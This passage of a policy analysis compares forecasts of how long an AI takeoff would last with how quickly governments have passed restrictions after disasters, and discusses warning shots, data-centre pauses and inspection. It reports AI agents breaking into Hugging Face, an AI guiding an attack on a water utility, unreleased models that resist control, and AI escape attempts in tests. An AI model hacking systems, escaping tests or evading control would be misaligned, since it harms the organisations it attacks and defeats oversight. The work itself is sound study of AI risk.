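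The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once the automated researchers start work, compared with 2020–24. They supply 900 times as much thinking as the humans did, because there are 30 times as many of them and each thinks 30 times as fast. In a simple economic model, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace of progress by a factor of only 2.8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Thinking 30 times as fast raises it by a factor of only 5.5, because experiments run no faster than before. Together, these make progress about 15 times as fast. Other methods, including a survey of five AI researchers, gave figures of 5 or more. Davidson and Houlden chose a deliberately cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

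Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They reach the median by starting with Epoch's 1.4 for image recognition and adjusting it five times. They double it to 2.8 because efficient training yields more capable models, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They reduce it to 3 because experiments would have to share a fixed amount of computing power, to 1.7 because no new scales of hardware would become available, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. Several of these adjustments are each larger than the 0.2 by which the median exceeds one, and most rest on thin evidence.

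The last parameter is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden first compare AI with people, who learn using much less computation than a leading model needs. They then guess how much an ideal learner could improve on a person. They estimate 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates, and call this their most uncertain input.

The simulation picks a random value for each parameter from its range and calculates each doubling in turn, lowering r a little each time so that it reaches zero at the limit. It repeats the whole process many times. Doubling times change more gently than in the simple case. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p measures how much research speeds up when parallel labour is added and has a median of 0.3. At that median and r = 1.2, each doubling is about 3 per cent shorter than the one before, compared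 with 11 per cent in the simple case.

The initial jump in speed makes the result less sensitive to whether r is above or below one. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days, and three years of AI progress amounts to 24 doublings in the simulation's units. If r stayed constant, the formula would give about 6 months for those 24 doublings at r = 1.2 and about 17 months at r = 0.8. At these values, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. So even someone who expects progress to slow after automation should expect a fast first year, unless they also doubt the jump.

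Davidson and Houlden report these results:

| Progress, at recent rates | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

It took three years of progress to get from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to o3, which could reason through hard problems in science and mathematics. Davidson and Houlden think a jump of this size from AI that already matched the best human researchers would produce systems "significantly superhuman in many broad domains". That is close to the end point of T. They do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI.

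Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. It follows a single measure of ability and does not represent how AI systems would find improvements. It assumes that computing power stops growing, which makes the takeoff look slower than it probably would be. On the other hand, weaker systems might have found the easiest improvements before full automation, leaving less for their successors. To test this, they ran a version in which automation arrives gradually. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30 per cent, partly because they also had to assume higher returns at the earlier starting date. Adding the time needed to retrain each generation changed the results by at most two percentage points.

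The simulation also assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand a new system, check that it is safe or take legal advice, all of which a cautious company would do. It leaves out public reactions too, which Eth and Davidson suggest might swing back and forth as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic, with barriers going up when progress seemed too fast and coming down when it seemed too slow. The durations here are therefore estimates of how long a takeoff would last if nobody intervened.

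### The 18-month and 36-month scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts its timeline at an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI system that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. At that point, people might still decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill the group calls research taste. AI can do all the research only when it also matches the best human researcher's taste.

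AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is less explosive than Forethought's model in one respect, because of its emphasis on taste. In its median case, improvements in taste alone can't sustain an accelerating loop, because each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. But the model also lets computing power grow, so AI can go on to become superintelligent even where taste alone can't sustain the loop. The group counts an AI system as superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

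Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 per cent chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take under a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take under three. With Lifland's settings, the model had produced 26 and 43 per cent. Lifland raised these figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the rest of the economy, and because researchers with unlimited labour could move to work that needs fewer experiments. These considerations are reasonable, but the increase from 43 to 60 per cent is a personal judgement about factors outside the model.

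The figure of 18 months comes from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which described how outside assessors might limit the risks that companies take. The paper supposed, "for the sake of example", that a takeoff at full speed would last that long, measured from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This period starts and ends earlier than T, because people may still be directing the research when it starts and AI may not yet be far beyond the best experts when it ends.

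Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, used the 18 months as the baseline for an economic model of a pause agreed between two rival powers, and added a slow case of 36 months with the same start and end points. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes these inputs as illustrative. The AI Futures forecasts that Gan cites for the same interval have medians between 9 and 18 months and 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years. By the group's own forecasts, a decade-long takeoff is unlikely but plausible.

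Progress in Gan's model speeds up sharply toward the end. Computing power doubles every six months, and AI systems at the end make research ten times as productive as those at the start. On a scale of ability from zero at the Automated Coder to one at the end point, the 18-month takeoff reaches the halfway mark after about 15 months and the end three months later. In the 36-month version, the same formula puts the halfway mark at about month 32. Doubling the length of the takeoff therefore adds about 17 months to the first half of the scale and only about one month to the second. These figures depend on productivity assumptions that Gan chose rather than measured, but any accelerating takeoff will have the same general shape.

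The estimates are easier to compare side by side.

| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | AI can do all the research | After 3 years' worth of progress | Under 1 year: about 60% |
| Lifland | AI can do all the coding | Superintelligence | Under 1 year: 30%. Under 3 years: 60% |
| AI Futures Project, worked example | AI can do all the coding | AI dominates top experts | 18 months |
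| Gan, slow case | AI can do all the coding | AI dominates top experts | 36 months |

Nobody in the table expects a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, one lasting minutes, hours or days. Their estimates roughly agree, but they are not independent, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from four separate studies. Forethought and the AI Futures Project use much of the same data from Epoch, read and criticise each other's work, and both believe the question is worth modelling. Gan took the baseline from the AI Futures Project.

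### Reasons to expect a slower takeoff

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose objections Davidson and Houlden cite, accept the models' framework but doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or a little over three doublings. If they are right, automation would bring a burst of improvement, and then researchers would have to wait for more chips. Davidson and Houlden expect several orders of magnitude, but their argument depends on how far software is from its limits, the parameter they are least confident about.

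Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the framework. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Invention can be quick while the other stages are slow, because organisations take time to change their habits and regulators demand evidence before allowing AI where a mistake could kill. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, could not learn everything they needed from simulations. They also had to gather experience on real roads, and to do so gradually because crashes hurt people.

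This is good evidence that AI will transform hospitals more slowly than enthusiasts expect. It applies less well to AI research, where the inventors are the first users and a mistake usually just wastes an experiment. An AI company doesn't need to persuade hospitals or regulators before it uses one model to help train the next. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies more strongly to the end of the takeoff. If some abilities can only come from long experience outside the laboratory, AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics in months but still take years to surpass people at running a factory.

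Luuk (2026), a scientist at the drug company Pfizer, makes a similar argument mathematically in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Luuk argues that intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test but doesn't shorten the test. In the model, a perfect researcher always picks an idea that works, while an ordinary one does so by insight a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. If one idea in ten works, the ordinary researcher succeeds on 19 per cent of attempts (10 per cent by insight, plus a tenth of the remaining 90), so the perfect researcher progresses only about five times as fast. The advantage never exceeds tenfold, however rare good ideas become.

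Luuk then simulated researchers in two settings, one where tests were quick, as they are on a computer, and another where each test took 100 times as long, as physical experiments might. Even a perfect researcher needed about 9 units of time to make all the available discoveries in the quick setting and about 900 in the slow one, because it still had to wait for tests to finish.

The ceiling of ten follows from the skill gap Luuk assumed, so it isn't evidence of how much better than people an AI system could be. The fixed length of each test matters more here. Luuk concedes that trial and error can run much faster in purely digital domains, and research on AI software is largely digital. The model also leaves out an unusual feature of AI research, which is that a successful experiment can make later ones faster. For example, a better training algorithm shortens the next training run, whereas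 a chemist's discovery rarely speeds up chemical reactions in general.

Still, the paper notes that digital systems can have long testing delays too, and a training run of several months is one. Luuk and Forethought therefore disagree mainly about how far researchers can shorten their tests. Luuk's argument is strong where the tests are physical, as in drug development or the design of new chip factories. It is a good reason to doubt that superhuman software would immediately bring superhuman medicine or manufacturing, but less reason to doubt that the software could arrive quickly.

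### How much of the research AI already does

Takeoff has not started by any of these definitions, but AI systems already do a substantial part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The increase may understate the agents' improvement if researchers, who choose which tasks to hand over, had begun giving them harder ones.

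*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents managed 79 per cent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. OpenAI said that people were still central to AI development, but some of its researchers were using agents heavily enough to run up bills of up to $23,000 a day.

The tasks that AI can't do well limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. To make it 20 times as fast, AI would have to do 95 per cent of the work. The last few tasks that only people can do therefore have a disproportionate effect, and research could speed up sharply when AI learns to do them.

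More activity by AI agents also doesn't necessarily mean more research progress. In September OpenAI reported that its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered. An agent that spends all night on an experiment that fails adds as much to the total as one that finds a better algorithm in the same time.

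*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast that builds on the AI Futures Model, cites two surveys of Anthropic employees. In the first, employees estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later they estimated 4 times. The forecasters expect full automation of coding to correspond to a speedup of about 20 times. They estimate that the amount by which the speedup factor exceeds one doubles every three and a half to five months, after allowing for an unusually strong model at the time of the later survey. At that rate, the speedup would reach 20 times roughly a year after that survey.

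People judge their own productivity poorly, and the forecasters assume that Anthropic's staff overestimate the gain. A constant exaggeration would not affect the trend much, but one that grew with their enthusiasm would. The figures also cover only coding, and a company whose programmers work 20 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments.

OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Independent forecasts depend heavily on how researchers extend present trends. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because changing one parameter can move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a steady or an increasing rate,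 and METR suspects the available data can't settle the question.

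## Comparing the response lag with the takeoff duration

A restriction arrives in time if developers comply with it before the takeoff is over. Let s be the time from the start of the takeoff to the incident, with a negative value if the incident comes first. The time left after the incident is T − s, so the restriction arrives in time if

L < T − s.

Suppose a takeoff lasts 18 months and an AI system causes a serious accident six months into it. A law that binds developers nine months after the accident would come three months before the takeoff ends, while one that takes 17 months would come five months after it ends. If the accident had happened six months before the takeoff began (s = −6), even the slower law would have come seven months before the takeoff ended.

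### The chance of arriving in time

Nobody knows when an incident would happen, so the simplest assumption is that it is equally likely at any moment of the takeoff. If the response lag is L months and the takeoff lasts T months, restrictions then come in time only if the incident happens in the first T − L months. The chance of that is 1 − L/T, or zero if L exceeds T.

The table applies this formula to five lags from past cases. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling after five weeks. The three quickest American statutes took about nine months on average. The Oil Pollution Act took 17 months, and the Dodd-Frank Act took 22. A "head start" is how long before the takeoff the incident would have to occur.

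| Response lag | 6-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 98% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 5 weeks | 81% | 94% | 97% |
| 9 months | 0%: needs a 3-month head start | 50% | 75% |
| 17 months | 0%: needs an 11-month head start | 6% | 53% |
| 22 months | 0%: needs a 16-month head start | 0%: needs a 4-month head start | 39% |

These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. They overstate the chances for statutes, because the lags are measured only to the president's signature and companies often had months or years more to comply. In the table, an emergency order has a good chance of coming in time in all three takeoffs, but a new statute has no chance in the shortest. In the 18-month takeoff, cutting the lag from 17 months to nine raises the chance from 6 to 50 per cent.

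Using only a middle estimate of T can be misleading. If the three takeoffs in the table were equally likely, a 17-month law would have about a 19 per cent chance of arriving in time, three times its chance in the 18-month takeoff alone. Nearly all of that chance comes from the 36-month case, so relying on ordinary legislation mostly means relying on takeoff being slow.

The assumption of a single incident is also artificial. If three independent incidents occurred during an 18-month takeoff, and each was certain to provoke a law within nine months, the chance that at least one came early enough would be 88 per cent. But most accidents provoke no law. If each incident had only a one-in-three chance of provoking one, the chance of a timely law would fall to 42 per cent, which is lower than with a single incident that was certain to provoke a law.

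### How much a late halt would prevent

A halt in the middle of a takeoff can prevent more than half of the progress, although the condition counts a restriction as either in time or too late. In the ten-doubling example with r = 1.2, which lasts 6.3 months, about 3.6 doublings are complete halfway through. The software is then 12 times as efficient as at the start, whereas by the end it would be about a thousand times as efficient. A halt one month before the end would leave it about 170 times as efficient.

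If progress slows during the takeoff, a late halt prevents less progress. At r = 0.8, about 6.9 of the ten doublings are complete halfway through the takeoff period. However, that takeoff lasts 25 months, so a law is much more likely to arrive before the midpoint.

Acceleration may also make restrictions less likely to arrive in time, because accidents may depend on how capable AI systems have become rather than on how many months have passed. Suppose that in the r = 1.2 example an incident is equally likely during each doubling, and that the lag is half the length of the takeoff. The incident must then come within the first 3.6 of the 10 doublings, so the chance of restrictions arriving in time is 36 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if every doubling took equally long.

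It is also unknown which doubling would be the dangerous one. AI systems might pass Bostrom's crossover, after which their own work drives most of their improvement, well before the tenth doubling. If the deadline were the fifth doubling, developers would have to stop within four months instead of 6.3. Halving the number of doublings shortens the available time by only about a third, because the early doublings are slower.

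To stop a takeoff, a halt must also last. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a plan in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If officials lifted a halt to AI research as quickly as they lifted the drilling moratorium or the order against Anthropic, the takeoff would resume roughly where it had stopped, and the companies would have had some time to plan.

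### Incidents before the takeoff

If an incident is equally likely at any moment from b months before the takeoff until its end, the chance that restrictions arrive before the takeoff ends is 1 − L/(T + b), where L is the response lag and T is the length of the takeoff, both in months. If the takeoff lasts 18 months and a law takes 17 months to pass and take effect, the chance is 6 per cent when the incident can happen only during the takeoff, and 43 per cent when it can also happen in the year before.

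Whether there will be such a period is part of a wider dispute. Sarma and colleagues ask whether improvement beyond human level will be "observable in time to respond". They cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano for the gradual view, which holds that developers will deploy each improvement and its effects will be visible before the next major advance. If so, serious accidents should come early. But if companies keep their best systems for internal research, the public may see few effects until late in the takeoff.

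The incidents of 2026 came before the full automation of AI research, but possibly not long before. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the leading laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). OpenAI's target for this is March 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* projects that the Automated Coder would arrive earlier, in mid-2027, if progress continued at three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*, the same forecasters' 2025 scenario.

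| Takeoff starts | Ends if it lasts 6 months | Ends if it lasts 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 (Automated Coder) | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| March 2028 (OpenAI's target) | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| September 2028 (end of Hobbhahn's two years) | March 2029 | March 2030 |

The milestones in the table differ slightly, and any of them could slip by years. If the dates hold, a law that followed the break-in at Hugging Face as quickly as the Oil Pollution Act followed the Exxon Valdez spill would arrive in December 2027, just in time for the earliest end date. A law that took as long as Dodd-Frank would arrive in May 2028, too late only for that date. If Congress could pass nothing until a new president took office in January 2029, the law would be too late in three of the six cases.

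This is more hopeful than the first table, but it assumes that the break-in has set a binding restriction in motion. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that on 23 July House members unveiled a bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Seven weeks later, senators from both parties were still asking OpenAI for information, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026). The subcommittee held its hearing 81 days after the break-in. A head start helps only if lawmakers use it, and Congress had 12 years to act between the Argo Merchant and Exxon Valdez spills.

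Early incidents also tend to be small, so they may not legally count as incidents. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require developers to report an incident only if it has caused actual harm. In California, for example, copying a model's weights without authorisation is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

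The paper proposes earlier reporting when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. A takeoff inside a company could meet all three conditions without having hurt anybody. If the rules required reporting only after harm, officials might not learn of the takeoff until most of T had passed.

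### Whether a larger shock would shorten the lag

The size of a disaster explains little about how fast a law followed. The United States took 22 months to pass a law in response to the gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, but only eight months to pass one in response to the Enron bankruptcy, which killed nobody. The speed depended more on whether the victims were American, whether a bill already existed, and how much the affected companies stood to lose.

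A second incident of the same kind seems more likely to prompt restrictions than a single large one. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash, when it was hard to argue that the first had been a freak event. Similarly, a second break-in by AI agents might persuade officials who had attributed the first to OpenAI's unusual test conditions.

A much larger AI disaster could still frighten Congress into acting within weeks, as it did after 11 September. But more capable AI systems can do more damage, so the largest shocks will probably come later. A law comes in time only if the sum of L and s is shorter than T. Suppose a minor accident in month 2 would lead to a binding law in month 16, while a disaster in month 10 would lead to one in month 17. The disaster halves the lag from 14 months to seven, but the law still arrives a month later than it would have after the minor accident.

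Companies might also slow their research out of fear before any law takes effect. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* forecasts how quickly AI would advance if companies went as fast as is technically feasible, and frightened companies might go slower. OpenAI, for instance, delayed its most advanced training runs after the break-in. If 12 months of a takeoff remained and every leading company worked at two thirds of its usual speed, the rest would take 18 months, and a law that took 17 months would come just in time. But each company would have a reason to let the others slow down instead.

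### Whether AI could speed up lawmaking

If AI systems can do a year's research in a month, perhaps they can also help a legislature work that much faster. Hugging Face used AI tools to detect the agents in its servers. AI systems could also compare thousands of pages of logs, draft a bill overnight, and summarise the public comments that an agency must answer before it issues a rule.

But bargaining delayed the 1938 drug law more than drafting did. Suppose a 17-month lag consists of five months of analysis and drafting and 12 months of bargaining, hearings and waiting for votes. If AI did the analysis and drafting ten times as fast, L would fall to 12.5 months, and the chance of arriving in time in an 18-month takeoff would rise from 6 to 31 per cent. Even instant analysis and drafting would raise that chance only to 33 per cent.

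AI might help with the bargaining too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought) suggests that rival parties could send AI delegates to negotiate. The delegates could share their sides' secrets during the talks, because the parties could make them forget everything except the final deal. This could shorten disputes in which each side is bluffing about what it would accept. It would help less in a dispute like the one between the apple growers and the FDA, where each side understood the other's position and disliked it.

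Procedural requirements also limit how quickly a government can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States, for which a key meeting on emergency authorisation took place almost a month after the trial results. The FDA had to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Congress could shorten such notice periods, but it would have to do so in advance.

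The companies facing a restriction would also have AI, probably better than the government's. They could use their unreleased models to write objections, find weaknesses in a draft and prepare lawsuits. Officials might have only older systems or none. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that civil servants in sensitive posts in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best public models. Automation could lengthen the lag if it helped opponents of a restriction more than supporters.

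Deciding quickly also has risks. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis, thought that a decision within 24 hours "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". A legislature that used AI to pass a law in a week might halt the wrong research or drive research to places that inspectors could not reach.

### Whether an incident could disable the government

The incidents considered so far alarm a government but leave it intact. An AI system might instead damage the institutions that have to respond. If it shut down power grids, payment systems or government networks, officials would spend the first weeks restoring them. Research could continue in the meantime if the data centres had their own power supply, so the response lag L would grow while the takeoff duration T stayed the same.

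Liu's report on the Senate hearing describes a small version of this danger. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial machinery from hackers, told senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system had directed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly.

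Governments have passed laws during fairly severe disruption before. Letters containing anthrax closed congressional offices in October 2001, but Congress still passed the PATRIOT Act that month. In March 2020 it passed a relief package of about $2 trillion while COVID-19 was spreading among its members. In both cases, though, the law addressed the emergency itself. A pandemic caused with the help of AI could occupy a government for a year, and restrictions on AI research might be a low priority during that time.

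Severe enough damage would stop the laboratories from working too, so no law would be necessary. Chalmers would count that as a situational defeater. A backlash would be least effective after intermediate damage, if AI companies recovered faster than the state. The government might then need their systems for the recovery, which would give it a good reason not to switch them off.

### The dispute over warning shots

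The timing condition covers how early an incident must come, but not whether people would respond to it sensibly. Matthew Barnett, who doubts that a software explosion would last long, expects that they mostly would. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he objects to stories about AI that assume "an inattentive humanity". By late 2023, before AI had done much harm, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held an international summit on the subject, and prominent scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction.

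Barnett expected governments to adopt stricter and broader rules as companies released more powerful systems. Barnett argued that people often think ahead and listen to experts, that they naturally care about not being killed, and that AI would improve noticeably over years instead of suddenly. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, but worried more about legislators acting hastily and writing bad rules than about them doing too little.

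One of the stories Barnett criticised was written in 2022 by Hobbhahn, who later testified to the Senate. In it, there is a series of AI accidents, including one in which a medical AI model hacks a large cluster of chips and tries to recruit people online for an experiment. The public forgets the accidents as quickly as it would an oil spill. The philosopher Stefan Schubert replied that harm from a new technology that grows more powerful every year would alarm people much more than an oil spill, because they understand oil spills and don't expect each one to lead to something worse.

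A similar event then happened when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in compromising Hugging Face, according to testimony that Liu reported. Eleven weeks later, the attack was the main example at a Senate hearing, where Hobbhahn told senators, "These are our warning shots." Schubert was right that such an event would stay in the news for more than a few days.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, are much less optimistic. In an online supplement to the book, *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that an AI system capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down. Any accident that people survive will therefore come from a weaker system, and people may learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to create a pandemic,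 for instance, AI companies could say that misuse was the real danger and that they had to build better AI to defend against it.

They also expect people to get used to warnings. The first time an AI system tries to escape in a laboratory test, it is news, but a slightly more competent attempt a few months later is not. Engineers also learn little from a shock if they do not understand what they have built. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. By contrast, when an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

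The main precedent they cite is COVID-19. Some virologists do gain-of-function research, which can involve making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks, and many thought a leak might have started the pandemic. Yet governments did not ban the research. Soares (2022) had already drawn the comparison with AI in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. Few scientists do gain-of-function research and hardly anyone profits from it, so it should be far easier to ban than AI research, which has enormous economic forces behind it.

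Readers who replied to Soares pointed out that COVID-19 is only one example, and that governments can be good at one task and bad at another. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, destroyed most of the world's chemical weapons and banned the gases that damage the ozone layer. One reader recalled a finding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons are not very useful to a modern army, and manufacturers found substitutes for the gases. AI is extremely useful and has no obvious substitute, so these successes are weaker evidence than they seem that governments could restrict it.

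COVID-19 is also an unusually hard case because scientists never agreed on where the virus came from, and legislators are reluctant to ban an activity that may not have caused the disaster. An attack by AI agents can be easier to attribute, since the developer may have logs of what they did. If someone used AI to help create a pandemic, its origin would again be hard to establish, and it would also be hard to prove that the AI had made a difference.

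A shock can even speed up the activity that caused it, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The paper models a race in which a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally. A warning shot may convince both that this harm would be greater than they thought, but it makes leading and following worse by equal amounts, so neither has a new reason to slow down. A developer that trusts its own system more than its rival's may hurry to get there first. The exception in the model is a shock severe enough that governments make developers liable for the harm they cause. The result depends on the assumption of equal harm, so it would not apply to a company that expected its own executives to go to prison.

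The events of 2026 support Barnett's claims about attention more than those about restrictions. Many members of Congress were alarmed, but no federal restriction on AI research followed. Rules have not become steadily stricter either. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Public interest had also grown more slowly than some forecasters expected. In mid-2026, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* listed public interest as the biggest error in *AI 2027*, but said the survey chosen to measure it may have been a poor one.

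Barnett's forecast could come true even if restrictions came too late to stop a fast takeoff. If OpenAI met its target in March 2028 and a three-year takeoff followed, rules adopted in 2034 would fit the forecast but arrive about three years after the takeoff ended. Barnett's optimism depends on AI improving visibly over many years, so it assumes that T is long. Someone who expects a shorter takeoff could accept everything Barnett says about voters and politicians and still believe that restrictions would come too late.

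Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could use a minor AI accident to ban superintelligence, even if the system responsible was nowhere near superintelligent. They note that after the attacks of 11 September, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. But people in several governments would have to want the ban beforehand and be ready to act. This fits the history of disaster laws, in which the bills that passed quickly had usually existed before the disaster.

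### Decisions that have to begin years ahead

Eth and Davidson conclude from their analysis of software progress that policy and technical safeguards would have to be in place before a software intelligence explosion. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, some of this work has to start years earlier because treaties and new institutions are slow to negotiate and officials need time to learn the subject. An official who first hears of recursive self-improvement after an accident will have to judge between experts who disagree within days.

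The slowest decision may be who holds office. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that political terms last for years and that replacing a leader can take months or longer. If a takeoff began in March 2028 and lasted six months, it would end before the next presidential election. Barring deaths and resignations, the president and members of Congress who had to respond would all have been elected by November 2026.

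## Whether a restriction would stop research already under way

A restriction that arrives in time can still fail if it stops the wrong activity. A government can block public access to a model, halt the construction of data centres, or halt research inside AI companies. Only the last would directly stop recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the companies. In June and July 2026, American officials restricted public access to two models and limited the construction of data centres, but did not restrict internal research.

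### Closing models to the public

The June order against Anthropic cut off customers' access to two models, while the company's research continued. A company that loses its customers loses income, but it keeps the chips, researchers and models it needs to build the next generation.

The models that matter most in a takeoff may never have been released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and researchers had found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Others discussed keeping future models for internal use only, which would comply with any ban on public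 release but let automated AI research continue. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The sources were anonymous, but some capabilities of unreleased models are publicly known. An unreleased Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

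Banning public access to models could speed up research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that a company at full speed uses half its computing power to make models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers, all on the same chips. Gan doesn't consider a ban on public access, but under the paper's equations, a company that responded to one by moving its customers' chips to capability research would shorten an 18-month takeoff to under 15 months. The company would also lose its sales, so it could do this only while investors kept funding it.

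### Halting the construction of data centres

On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centres. She told the state's environmental regulator to stop processing certain permits for sites that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A developer who needs only local permits can still build, so the pause is narrower than the moratorium on construction reported in headlines.

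Developers whose state applications were complete by 14 July can also go ahead, and more than 130 data centres already operate in the state, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Hochul said the pause would last about a year, but her order has no fixed end date and continues until officials finish studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

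The order was a response to a backlash, but not to fear of an intelligence explosion. Hochul said she was concerned that households would pay for the power lines and other equipment that data centres need. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, she also exempted research facilities, including some at universities and the Empire AI consortium. She probably would not have exempted AI research if she had been worried about recursive self-improvement.

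The legislature had passed a stricter bill on 4 June that would impose a one-year moratorium on state permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul's staff said an order was the fastest way to act while they negotiated over the bill. Hochul had still not signed the bill by 2 December, when its supporters held a rally (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

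A single state's pause has little effect on a takeoff, because a company that cannot build in New York can build in Ohio. If every government froze the stock of AI chips on the day a takeoff began, Davidson and Houlden's estimates would barely change, because they already assume that computing power stops growing. But in Gan's model, where research also depends on new chips, the freeze would stretch an 18-month takeoff to about 32 months. The extra 14 months equal the median lag of the American disaster laws, so such a freeze could give a legislature time to halt the research itself. A real freeze would take effect more slowly, because governments usually let developers finish projects they have begun, as New York did.

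### What inspectors would have to see

To confirm that research had stopped, an inspector would need a complete list of the company's chips, including any it rents. Gan summarises the AI Futures Project's proposed terms for a pause between the United States and China. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited clusters. Each country's research would also become transparent to the other.

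Inspectors would have to count a company's chips and also find out what they are used for, which is harder because permitted work can look very much like forbidden work. A model uses the same chips in much the same way whether it is writing code for a paying customer or code to build its own successor, and safety researchers also train models. An inspector would therefore need to see what the company asked its AI agents to do and what it did with the results, which is the information the company most wants to keep from competitors.

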